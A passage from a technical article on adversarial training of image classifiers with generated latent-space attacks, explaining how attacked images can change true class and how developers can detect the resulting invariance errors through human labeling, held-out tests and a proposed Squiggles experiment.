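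Better generators do not remove the problem for ordinary classes. *NatADiff* (2025) describes an attack that steers a diffusion model toward the region where two classes meet. As its images approach the classifier's decision boundary, they contain more contextual cues from the other class. Training on these images with the old label could teach the classifier to ignore cues that are only background, but the label may no longer be right if a cue is part of the object.

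### How to detect learned invariance errors

Developers can start by saving the attacked images used in training and asking people to label a random sample of them. A random sample is enough, unlike in a test of a certificate, because the classifier learns from all of these images, not just the worst one. If people find no changed labels in a sample of 300, the share of attacked images with changed labels is probably below 1%. The sample should cover several stages of training, since the attacks change as the classifier does. Images that people label differently can stay in training with their new labels.

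Developers need a separate set of images to find out what the classifier has learned, because labeling the training images does not show this. The set consists of images whose class has changed after a small latent step, as judged by human labelers. Developers can then compare how often a normally trained network and a latent-trained one still predict the original class, provided neither network was used to choose the images. If the rates are 10% and 25% on 200 images, the difference is about four standard errors. Accuracy under latent attack cannot replace this comparison, because invariance errors can raise that accuracy, as in the two-digit example.

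| Study | What should keep the label | Label check described with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues, FONTS | The program keeps the letter fixed | Correct by construction |
| Stutz and colleagues, real images | One generator per class | The team shows and discusses examples |
| Lin and colleagues | Small latent limit | None |
| Gowal and colleagues | Only fine styles change | None |
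| Xiao and colleagues | Conditional generators | None |
| Xian and colleagues | Pixel limit and feature penalty | None |

None of these studies tested whether latent training makes a classifier keep its answer when the true label changes, as Tramèr and colleagues did for pixel training. Accuracy on unmodified images improved in some of them, which makes widespread damage unlikely, but an ordinary test set contains few images near a class boundary and could miss damage there. The experiment could be run on Squiggles without human judges, because a program can compute whether a curve crosses itself. One network could train on latent attacks with the old labels and another with recomputed labels, and both could then be tested on curves that have just started or stopped crossing themselves.
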